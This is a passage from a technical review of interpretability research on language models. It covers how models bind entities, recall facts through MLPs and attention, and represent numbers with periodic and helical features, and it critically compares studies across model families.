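Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula that predicts the model's score for the item in group i:

Yᵢ = w_pos × N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex × [i = i_L] + w_ref × [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ varies with the position. Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. If the three mechanisms select groups 6, 9 and 14, for example, the formula gives a broad bump around group 6 and single spikes at 9 and 14. The lexical and reflexive weights also depend on which group each mechanism selects.

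They ran 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of the three groups and fitted the weights to 70% of the averaged results. To test the formula, they compared its predictions with the model's probabilities using Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap. The table shows results for a task about musicians, averaged over the answer's three possible positions in its group.

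| Formula | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Position alone, spread over nearby groups | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Position alone, one exact group | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite the score of 0.44 for exact position in Gemma against what they call the prevailing view. That is below the 0.50 for a uniform guess, but the comparison understates the importance of position, because a formula that puts all its probability on one group scores very badly whenever the model chooses a neighbouring one. Letting the probability spread around that group raises the score for position alone to 0.76. The result rules out exact position as the only mechanism, but position could still be the largest of the three contributions.

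The evidence for the fitted formula is also narrower than the evidence from the interventions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the formula only to Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, on two tasks, and to no Llama model. The mixtures differ somewhat between the two models. When the answer comes first in its group, leaving out the reflexive term lowers the similarity from 0.95 to 0.69 in Gemma but only from 0.94 to 0.86 in Qwen. This difference may come from model size rather than family, because the two models differ in size and position became more effective in larger Qwen models.

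### Rebinding after a swap

The pairs in all these tasks stay the same throughout the prompt. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studied what happens when the pairs change. In its example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The prompt then tells the model to swap the contents of S and R and asks what R contains.

A model could update its record of both boxes as soon as it reads the instruction. Alternatively, it could leave the original record alone and redirect the search when the question comes. If the boxes have IDs 0, 1 and 2, the swap then works as a rule ρ for looking up IDs:

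ρ(0) = 1, ρ(1) = 0, ρ(2) = 2

Given a question about R, whose ID is 0, the model searches for ID 1 and finds "sock" at its first mention in the prompt.

Oh and Demberg's results favour redirection. In Gemma-2-9B, information about the sock went from its original mention to the final position without passing through the box labels. Patching the full stop after the swap instruction changed the answer less than patching the final position, and it mainly affected the box in the question. If the model had made a complete update at the swap, patching there should have affected the other boxes too.

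Path patching was then used to search for a circuit in Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. In three of the models, a circuit containing 4% to 11% of the heads reached an accuracy of 0.84 to 0.91, compared with 0.34 to 0.38 for random heads. Llama-3.2-3B reached 0.71 both with its circuit and with all its heads, so the full model is itself less reliable at the task.

The circuits have a similar structure, but the search encouraged this by using five fixed stages, with roles adapted from the earlier fine-tuning study. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.2-3B, no heads from the fifth group remained after pruning. A test of what one group of heads does is better evidence. Oh and Demberg copied that group's attention patterns from a prompt where the answer was in a different place. In Gemma-2-9B, this raised the logit of the object at that place in the original prompt by 6.79. As a control,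 they copied the patterns from a prompt with different objects but the same boxes and swap, and the logit of that prompt's answer rose by only 0.26. The heads therefore select where to look and don't carry the object. The corresponding heads did the same in Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, though not clearly in Llama-3.2-3B.

### Queries and keys

If these heads find the right place by matching an ID in the query with an ID in the key, changing either ID should redirect their attention. Changing both in the same way should restore the match and cancel the effect. Oh and Demberg estimated the difference between two IDs from average queries and keys, and added it to the query, the key or both. The table shows the change in the log ratio of attention to the new place to attention to the original one.

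| Model | Query changed | Keys changed | Both changed | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 | −0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

A value of 2.66 means the ratio grew about 14-fold (e^2.66 ≈ 14.3). Gemma-2-9B behaves as the matching account predicts. In the two Llama models, changing the keys redirects attention, changing the query does little, and changing both doesn't cancel the effect. Oh and Demberg conclude that the families share a strategy but implement it differently, with the ID in both queries and keys in Gemma but mainly in keys in Llama.

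The Llama result holds when the test includes only prompts that Llama-3.2-3B answers correctly. The Gemma result depends heavily on one model, because the shifts in Gemma-3-12B are small. Changing the query there multiplies the ratio by only about 1.3, and the largest shift (0.87) comes from changing only the objects' keys. The interventions also assume that an ID adds roughly the same vector to every query. If Llama's queries encode IDs differently, the test would understate their role.

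Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, found a closer match between queries and keys in Llama-3.1-8B. They used lists of nine objects in boxes and selected nine heads that often attended to the correct box. For order, they calculated

ΔC = E[q kᵀ | same order] − E[q kᵀ | different order]

where q is the query at the last token, k is the key at a box label, and E is an average over prompts. The first average uses the box whose place in the list matches that of the object in the question, and the second uses the other boxes. Subtracting removes whatever queries and keys have in common regardless of order. The main directions in ΔC then show which parts of the query and key spaces carry order. Lee and colleagues used a similar comparison to isolate the identity of the object in the question.

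Order usually took up two or three dimensions, and identity nine or ten. When Lee and colleagues swapped either part alone between the keys of the correct box and another box, some attention moved to the other box. Swapping both parts moved most of it, while swapping random parts of the same size had almost no effect. This evidence from inside individual heads supports the combination of positional and lexical mechanisms that Gur-Arieh and colleagues had inferred from the model's answers. Lee and colleagues ran the same interventions on Qwen3-4B.

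In Lee and colleagues' plots, Llama's queries and keys for the same ordering ID line up. This seems to conflict with Oh and Demberg's finding that queries have a weak effect in the same model, but the two studies examined different tasks and heads, and Lee and colleagues intervened only on the keys. The alignment shows that Llama's queries contain order information, but not how much changing that information would affect the answer. Editing the queries within the same few dimensions would test this directly.

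### Similar information in different places

The best-replicated finding is that models keep information about order, independent of specific names and objects, and use it to retrieve answers. Editing or copying that information changed the answers in Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, which come from four developers. The prompts are much less varied than the models. Dai and colleagues, Oh and Demberg, and the fine-tuning study all adapted Kim and Schuster's box puzzles, and most of the other prompts are also short statements in a fixed pattern. Order information could matter less in prose that introduces people and objects irregularly.

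The mechanism's location varies more. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had to find the last layer before retrieval separately for each of their nine models, although it stayed the same across tasks within a model. Oh and Demberg identified heads that select where to look. In Gemma-2-9B, 16 of these 17 heads are in layers 21 to 32 of 42, about 50–76% of the way through the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, 18 of 25 are in layers 11 to 18 of 32, about 34–56% of the way through. A researcher who searched Llama only at the relative depths where most of Gemma's heads are would therefore miss most of Llama's.

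## Corrupting and restoring activations to test two-stage factual recall

The binding experiments relied on facts the models could already recall, such as the capital of Thailand. Two studies of GPT models proposed an account of this recall. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced much of it to MLPs at the last token of the subject, such as the end of "Needle" in "The Space Needle is in downtown". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, extended the account to two stages. In the enrichment stage, early MLPs add many attributes of the subject to the vector at its last token. In the extraction stage, attention heads in later layers select the requested attribute and move it to the end of the prompt.

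### One fact, step by step

Causal tracing damages the model's information about the subject, then repairs one part of the computation to see whether the answer comes back. For the Space Needle prompt, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL three times. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save every activation. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors of "Space Needle", so the model loses much of the information about which landmark this is. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's input vectors. In the third run, they add the noise again but restore one saved activation, and the rest of the computation continues from there. The indirect effect of that activation is

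IE = P(Seattle | noise, activation restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knows, the correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token raised it to 15.0%, an indirect effect of about 6.5 points, or roughly a third of the 18.5 points lost. Restoring attention outputs at the same token recovered only 1.6 points. Both figures come from restoring ten consecutive layers, because restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect.

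Meng and colleagues also restored the whole residual stream at the last subject token while "severing" the MLPs there, which means holding their outputs at the corrupted values. Restoring an early layer then no longer helped, but restoring a later layer still did. The answer must therefore depend on the MLPs in between. Severing attention did not produce this pattern.

Sometimes an earlier part of the subject matters instead of its last token. For example, GPT-2 XL relied on "Mitsubishi" rather than "Electric" when it recalled that Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters in Tokyo.

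### Enrichment and extraction in two GPT models

Geva and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from EleutherAI, each on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. To see what the enriched vector contains, they applied the logit lens at the last subject token. For "Iron Man", GPT-2 XL's top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They also measured the share of the top 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Setting early MLP outputs to zero over ten layers cut it by about 88%, while doing the same to attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

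To test extraction, they blocked the last position from attending to the subject over several consecutive layers. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt had the largest effect in earlier layers, so information about the relation ("is in downtown") seems to reach the last position before information about the subject.

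They also checked attention's output at the last position. In 68.2% of GPT-2 XL's prompts, the answer was the top token in at least one attention layer's output, compared with 31.3% for MLPs. The attention figure fell to 30.2% when the last position could not attend to the subject.

So the original evidence already comes from two developers' models. Meng and colleagues also traced GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter EleutherAI model, and found the same early MLP site there and in GPT-J. However, early attention at the last subject token was more noticeable in these two models than in GPT-2.

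### Seventeen models, four developers

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) extended these tests to 17 models and concluded that Qwen recalls facts differently. They sampled 100 facts that the model being tested completed correctly, and used noise of three standard deviations, as before. They grouped the models into four families, but other developers pretrained the models in one of them.

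| Family in the study | Models | Who pretrained them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-2 Small, Medium, Large and XL; GPT-J | OpenAI; EleutherAI |
| LLaMA | Llama-3.2-1B and 3B; Llama-3.1-8B | Meta |
| Qwen | Qwen2.5-0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B | Alibaba |
| DeepSeek | R1 distillations at 1.5B, 7B, 8B and 14B | Alibaba (three); Meta (one) |

DeepSeek made its distillations by training existing Qwen and Llama models on the output of R1, its much larger reasoning model. Choe and colleagues report that the distilled models generally resemble their base models. The Qwen-based ones show early attention effects, and the Llama-based one does not. As with other fine-tuned models, this resemblance probably comes from inherited weights, so the distillations do not independently support the Qwen result. The 7B distillation also gave inconsistent results.

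In the restoration test, early MLPs at the last subject token had large effects in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, as the original account predicts. Qwen2.5-1.5B and its distillation also had large effects in early attention layers. In their appendix on the other model sizes, Choe and colleagues report that Qwen models rely on both early attention and early MLPs. This is a weaker claim than their headline conclusion that attention contributes more than MLPs.

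### Restoration against severing

The severing test did not support that conclusion. Choe and colleagues severed the layers where each module's effect was most concentrated and measured how much of the indirect effect disappeared.

| Model | Attention severed | MLPs severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

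By this measure, Qwen depends on its MLPs at least as much as GPT-2 XL does, and less on attention. Choe and colleagues argue that severing underestimates attention's role because information can take other routes around a severed layer.

The disagreement may also arise because the severing test restores the state at the last subject token but leaves the earlier tokens of the name noisy. Attention in the following layers reads those noisy tokens whether or not it is severed, so severing it changes little. Restoring an attention output, by contrast, brings back what that layer collected from the undamaged name. Early attention could therefore have a large restoration effect and a small severing effect if it collects information from the rest of the name.

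Choe and colleagues instead knocked out attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token by setting them to zero over five consecutive layers. They then counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Knocking out early MLPs lowered this count sharply in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and its distillation, knocking out early attention also caused a large drop.

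A five-layer window covers about 10% of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, 18% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's 28 and 31% of Llama-3.2-1B's 16, so the intervention differs between models. Later layers may also compensate for a knockout, as they do for ablated heads. The count measures whether the model still produces words related to the subject, not whether it answers correctly.

The results also vary within families. Knockouts point to early MLPs in Llama-3.1-8B but to early attention in Llama-3.2-3B, even though the restoration test showed no clear attention effect in the 3B model. GPT-2 Large showed an early attention effect in the restoration test, unlike GPT-2 Small and Medium. If Choe and colleagues had tested only Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2 Large from these two families, the contrast with Qwen would have looked much weaker.

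### Storing facts or assembling names

Choe and colleagues interpret the Qwen result as showing that early attention layers store facts. But attention also has to combine the tokens of a name. GPT-2 splits "Pietro Mennea", the name of an Italian sprinter, into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". An MLP at "nea" processes only that position, so it can't identify him until attention has brought over information from the other tokens. Knocking out early attention might therefore prevent the tokens from being combined but leave the stored fact intact.

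Every model has to assemble the name, so this step alone doesn't explain why Qwen stands out. Meng and colleagues suggested that GPT-J and GPT-NeoX showed more early attention than GPT-2 XL because they have fewer layers and must gather the name in one or two of them. Choe and colleagues object that GPT-2 Small and Medium and Llama-3.2-3B are also fairly shallow but show no clear attention effect. Depth is therefore not the whole explanation, but models of similar depth could still differ in how many layers they use to gather the name. A model that gathers most of it in one layer would show a large attention effect there, while one that does so over several layers might show little in any of them. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the effect is concentrated in the fourth layer.

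Choe and colleagues tested the role of long names by repeating the restoration experiment on 100 prompts with single-token subjects. Qwen2.5-1.5B and its distillation still showed stronger early attention effects than the GPT models, which suggests that the need to combine a name's tokens doesn't fully explain the difference. They conclude that reliance on early attention is an intrinsic property of Qwen.

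That conclusion is too strong for this test, which covered only one Qwen model and its descendant. An attention head can attend to its own position, so it can copy or transform information about a single-token subject. Restoring the head's output then gives later MLPs a cleaner version of the subject, even if the head adds no facts about it. A more direct test would restore the early attention outputs while holding the later MLPs at their corrupted values. If the correct answer returned, attention itself would be supplying the attribute.

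### Whether the architecture explains the difference

Choe and colleagues' abstract attributes the Qwen result to "architectural variations", but their own comparison of the models gives little support for this.

| Model | Attention type | MLP width | Total heads | Vocabulary | Recall concentrated in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Multi-head | 6,400 | 1,200 | 50,257 | Early MLPs |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Grouped-query | 8,192 | 512 | 128,256 | Early MLPs |
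| Llama-3.1-8B | Grouped-query | 14,336 | 1,024 | 128,256 | Early MLPs |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Grouped-query | 8,960 | 336 | 151,936 | Early attention |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Grouped-query | 13,824 | 1,920 | 152,064 | Early attention |

Qwen and Llama use the same type of attention, and both, unlike GPT-2, use rotary position encoding. Both Qwen models have MLP widths between those of the two Llama models, and one Qwen model has the fewest heads in the table while the other has the most. Vocabulary size separates Qwen from the other models, but Llama's vocabulary is much closer in size to Qwen's than to GPT-2's. If architecture determined where recall happens, Llama should probably resemble Qwen more than GPT-2.

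Choe and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that no single factor they examined explains the pattern, and suggest that design choices interact with training. Their comparison leaves out training data, which also differs between these families. Their results are evidence that Qwen2.5 differs from the other models, but not evidence of why.

A much larger change in how a model works can leave the early MLP site in place. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) traced facts in two diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens using the words on both sides. They compared LLaDA-8B, which was trained from scratch, with Llama-3-8B, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B. All four models had an early site at the last subject token, carried mainly by MLPs. The site was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts about which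 the paired models were equally confident.

### Other evidence on Qwen, Llama and Gemma

Park and Jo's results support part of the Qwen finding. Qwen2.5-7B and Dream also showed early attention effects, while Llama-3-8B and LLaDA did not. But Park and Jo describe these effects as secondary to the MLP site. Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights, so its agreement with Qwen is probably inherited, as with the DeepSeek distillations.

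*Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) also found strong early attention effects in Qwen2.5-7B, roughly in layers 1 to 5, along with MLP effects. It treats attention as a second store of facts. But the effects were strongest at the middle and last tokens of the subject, where a model would also be combining the parts of a long name.

Three studies report early attention effects in Qwen2.5, so the observation is fairly secure. Its interpretation is less certain because all three rely on causal tracing in models from the same family. If restoring an attention output mainly restores the subject's name, repeating the procedure will produce the same ambiguous result.

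Choe and colleagues recommend that researchers who edit facts in Qwen-based models target attention more than MLPs. But when Park and Jo edited MLPs in Dream, whose weights come from Qwen, the model gave the new answer for 93–95% of the edited facts across different generation settings. This doesn't prove that the MLPs held the original facts. As Park and Jo note, earlier work found that the best place to edit a fact can differ from the place causal tracing identifies.

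The original pattern also appeared when *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated the tracing and severing tests on Google's Gemma-2-2B. The gap between the effects of severing MLPs and severing attention was largest in layers 3 to 10.

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) used a different patching method to test whether enrichment finishes before extraction in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the method takes the activation at the name from one layer and supplies it unchanged to every later layer. If the model still answers "German", the name needs no further processing after that layer. For most facts, the earliest layer where this worked was in the early-to-middle range, as the two-stage account predicts.

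They then searched for the layers that the name must pass through before that point. Layers outside the candidate path received activations from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", those layers were unnecessary. Most facts needed several layers with gaps between them, and most also had at least one alternative path, usually longer and deeper.

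These results support the order of the stages in both families, but Hochman and colleagues patched whole layers, so they can't separate the effects of attention from those of MLPs. The gaps and alternative paths also complicate knockout comparisons, because a window of five layers may remove two necessary steps in one model and only one in another, and either model may have a second path outside the window.

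### What attention brings to the last position

Choe and colleagues' main tests concern the last subject token, so they provide little evidence about extraction. Park and Jo found a second site at the answer position in the upper layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, where attention mattered more than MLPs. Some effect is inevitable there because the model's prediction comes from that position. The result shows that attention brings useful information to the position at this stage, but not whether that information is the answer itself.

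Even in the GPT models, it is unclear how precisely attention selects the attribute. Geva and colleagues describe the last position as querying the subject for the relation in the prompt. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) identifies "subject heads" that extract the same attributes whatever the prompt asks. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", these heads still promote "basketball". *InversionView* (2024) likewise found that heads attending to the subject usually move its most important attribute. Geva and colleagues measured each attention layer as a whole, so their results don't rule out that the right answer could come from summing several heads that each respond to only part of the prompt.

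Lv and colleagues give MLPs a larger role at this stage. In their account, attention heads mainly bring the subject to the last position, and MLPs turn it into the answer. For "The capital of France is", two heads in GPT-2 Small (L9H8 and L10H0) attend to "France" and copy it to the last position. There, "France" is still more probable than "Paris" after layer 10's attention heads, and "Paris" overtakes it only after that layer's MLP.

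To find out what the MLPs contribute, Lv and colleagues approximated each one's output as

MLP output ≈ b + Σₕ wₕ aₕ + w_r r

where aₕ is the output of head h in the same layer, r is the residual stream entering the layer, and b is a vector that is the same for every prompt in the task. A positive wₕ means that the MLP strengthens a head's output, and a negative one means that it cancels some of it. In layer 9, L9H8 had the largest weight, at 0.08, while another head had −0.64. The MLP thus adds little to L9H8 directly and helps it more by weakening other heads.

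In layer 10, b pushes the prediction from the country towards its capital. Its cosine similarity with the direction from country to capital, such as from "France" to "Paris", averaged 0.946 over the task's countries, measured within the plane defined by the two words' output vectors. The figure for a layer of GPT-2 Large was 0.821. These values are weaker evidence than they appear, because the plane covers only two of the hundreds of dimensions in the residual stream. The two stages also aren't strictly separate, since L9H8's output-value weights already map some countries to their capitals.

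Lv and colleagues report the same general steps in OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, which is some of the more detailed evidence on extraction outside the GPT models. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, add evidence from GPT-2 Small, with a supplementary check in Pythia-6.9B. They gave the model a falsehood, such as "iPhone was developed by Google", and then asked it for the developer. They found that attention writes most of the information about the two competing answers to the last position. But the heads that favour "Apple" do so mainly by suppressing "Google", so the experiment is a poor test of how a model extracts a fact when nothing contradicts it.

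The choice of measurement could also hide the MLPs' role in a newer model family. Geva and colleagues counted an MLP as extracting the answer only if the answer was the top token in its output. Lv and colleagues applied the logit lens to the layer-10 MLP's output alone and found that the country and the capital each had a probability of about zero, even though adding that output made the capital more likely than the country. A researcher who applied Geva and colleagues' criterion to Llama 3 or Qwen could therefore conclude that attention extracts the answer even if MLPs complete the extraction.

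## Number representations under different tokenizers

Models from different families recall facts from much the same text, but their tokenizers split numbers differently. Llama 3 has a single token for 347, while Gemma 2 splits it into digits. If both models still represented the number in the same way, the tokenizer could not explain the similarity. Most research so far covers models that, like Llama 3, have single tokens for multi-digit numbers.

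### Periodic patterns in number embeddings

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, 2024) examined GPT-2 XL's embeddings (input vectors) for the numbers 0 to 520, each of which is a single token. They treated each dimension's values across these numbers as a sequence and used a Fourier transform to split it into waves of different periods. Waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 were unusually strong. A wave of period 10 has the same value at 7, 17 and 27, so it reflects the last digit, while a wave of period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

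Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL to add numbers up to 260, then filtered the outputs of its attention layers and MLPs to test whether it uses these waves. One filter removed waves with periods longer than about 10, and the other removed the shorter ones. Without either filter, the model was right 99.7% of the time.

| Outputs filtered | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
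|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The long waves give the approximate size of the answer, and the short ones determine its last digit. The model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 without long waves in its MLPs, and errors smaller than 6 without short waves in its attention layers. Zhou and colleagues found similar short waves in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, which they prompted with four worked examples instead of fine-tuning.

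A peak in the Fourier spectrum (a "spike") is weak evidence by itself. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Convergent Evolution* that even the raw frequencies of numbers in text have spikes. A spike at period 10 shows that numbers with different last digits have different average vectors, but the vectors within each group may vary so much that the groups overlap. Fu and colleagues therefore trained linear probes to predict a number's remainder from its embedding. In the table, a probe score of 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

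| Model | Divided by 2 | By 3 | By 5 | By 7 | By 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 99.4 | −3.5 | 98.5 | −9.4 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | −10.2 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 84.4 | 99.9 |

In all three models, the probes could recover the remainders that depend on the last digit. They could also recover the remainder after division by 3 in Llama-3-8B but not in GPT-2, so the families share only part of what their embeddings contain.

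*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus et al., 2025) compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The 63 strongest frequencies in the number embeddings were the same in every model. But all three families have a token for every number from 0 to 999, so this comparison doesn't test the effect of the tokenizer.

### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined these waves with a straight line. If h(a) is the residual-stream vector at the token for the number a, their model of it is

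h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where C is a matrix that they fit by regression. With a single period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, because the vector circles round as a grows while the linear term moves it steadily along. With four periods, it describes four circles that share one line.

The fit uses periods 2, 5 and 10 because the spectrum has peaks there, and period 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. The waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 have the same values for 37 and 87, so only the period-100 wave and the linear term differ between these numbers.

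Kantamneni and Tegmark tested three models on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. GPT-J and Pythia both come from EleutherAI, so the only cross-family comparison is between those two and Llama.

In the patching test, the model receives a problem with the wrong first number, such as 40 + 25 instead of 37 + 25. The researchers replace the activation at "40" with the helix's approximation of the activation for 37, then measure how much the logit of "62" rises. They compare this with patching in the actual activation for 37, and with approximating it using the circles alone, nine principal components or a nine-term polynomial. The table shows the rise in GPT-J at the best layer for each method.

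| Task | Actual activation | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

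For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the actual activation. It does better than the principal components, even though those are the directions along which the activations vary most. The principal components do better on division, multiplication and the equation, so GPT-J's number vectors probably contain something besides the helix that the model uses for these tasks.

The formula would not fit just any data. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to the numbers in shuffled order, patching it in did not restore the answer. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still worked on the other 20%. The helix and the circles also outperformed the other approximations in Pythia and Llama for most numbers of terms.

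### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating these circles, a procedure called the "Clock" algorithm. On the period-10 circle, each unit is a turn of 36°. For 37 + 25, the last digits give

7 × 36° + 5 × 36° = 252° + 180° = 432°

which is one full turn plus 72°. Since 72° is 2 × 36°, the last digit is 2, as in 62.

On the period-10 circle, 52, 62 and 72 share the same position. On the period-100 circle, 37 is at 133.2° and 25 is at 90°, and their sum of 223.2° is the position of 62. Neighbouring numbers there are only 3.6° apart, so a small error could turn 62 into 61, but the period-10 circle corrects such errors.

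The linear term alone would be even less reliable. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line almost perfectly to GPT-J's number vectors (R² = 0.997), but adding along this line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself.

To add two numbers, a and b, GPT-J first represents each as a helix. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, then move both helices to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits. In some layers, the nine-term helix for the sum fitted the last token's activation better than 27 principal components did. Modelling the inputs of about 1% of GPT-J's neurons with waves in a, b and a + b kept roughly 75% of the performance that the real inputs gave.

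The middle step is still unexplained. Adding two vectors doesn't add their angles, which requires products, as in

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs compute something like this, but they could not isolate the calculation.

The evidence for the procedure is weaker in Pythia and Llama, because the researchers analyzed individual heads, MLPs and neurons only in GPT-J. In the other two models, they patched in a helix for the sum at the last token, which had less effect in Llama. They take the results as compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock algorithm, but they also think Llama probably uses a modified version. The claim that the models use the Clock algorithm is too strong even for Pythia, since a model that found 62 by some other method could also store it as a helix.

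They suggest that Llama differs because its MLPs are gated, meaning they multiply two signals together. But the identity above requires multiplication, so gating isn't obviously evidence against rotation.

### Numbers without their own token

GPT-J has a token for every number up to 361, and Pythia has one for every number up to 557. Training can therefore shape the embedding of 37 directly in these models, as it can in Llama 3.

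Digit-splitting models such as Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and Qwen have no single embedding for 347. The embedding of its final "7" is the same as in 17 or 907, and the "3" can't receive information from the digits after it. Any helix for 347 must therefore form at the "7" or later, after attention has brought in information from the other digits. The absence of a helix in Gemma's embeddings would not be evidence about whether one forms in later layers. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that Gemma-2-9B must need extra steps to combine the digits, but they did not test this.

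These models also write answers one digit at a time. For 37 + 25, the model writes the "6" before the "2", so it must account for the carry from 7 + 5 before it writes anything. It could build a helix for 62 and read off the first digit, or it could compute the tens digit and the carry without representing 62 as a whole.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, tested a digit-splitting model, Mistral 7B, alongside Llama 3 8B. They gave each model numbers up to 2,000 and recorded the activation at the last token. For each digit d, they trained a probe to map this activation to a point on a circle:

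[cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10)]

On numbers left out of their training, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral, averaged over layers from the third onwards. In Mistral's best layer, they made no errors. Probes that represented the whole value on one large circle were right less than 1% of the time.

Mistral therefore brings the earlier digits to the last position, as a helix for the whole number would require. But the probes don't prove that it stores digits on circles, because a linear map could send ten unrelated digit vectors to ten points on a circle. Straight-line probes did worse, which favours circles, but the plots that show circular patterns directly come from Llama. Levy and Geva also did not test whether Mistral uses the digits it has collected.

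Fu and colleagues studied longer numbers, up to 999,999, in models with multi-digit tokens. In GPT-2 and Llama, their probes recovered the remainder after division by 10 almost perfectly from the middle-layer activation at the last token. The last token already contains the last digit, so this result isn't evidence that the models combine tokens. The probes also scored 92.1 for division by 1,000 in Llama-3-8B, but that model splits a six-digit number into two groups of three, so the last token often contains that remainder too. The remainder after division by 7 depends on the whole number, and the probes failed to recover it. But they had also failed on Llama-3-8B's single-token numbers, so we can infer little from this failure about how the model combines tokens.

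### Separate digits or one helix

Levy and Geva conclude that models represent numbers digit by digit instead of by value. For the last digit, this is consistent with the helix, because a circle that encodes the units digit is the same as a wave with period 10.

The accounts differ on the tens digit. On a tens-digit circle, 30 and 39 share a point, while 39 and 40 are 36° apart. On a period-100 circle, 39 is very close to 40 and further from 30. In a check relevant to this difference, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a period-100 helix to GPT-J's number representations, leaving out numbers ending in 3, then looked at where those numbers fell. For example, 93 fell between 89 and 95, as expected on a continuous circle. On a tens-digit circle, it would have been with 95 and well away from 89. Neither team ran this check on Mistral, where it would be more informative.

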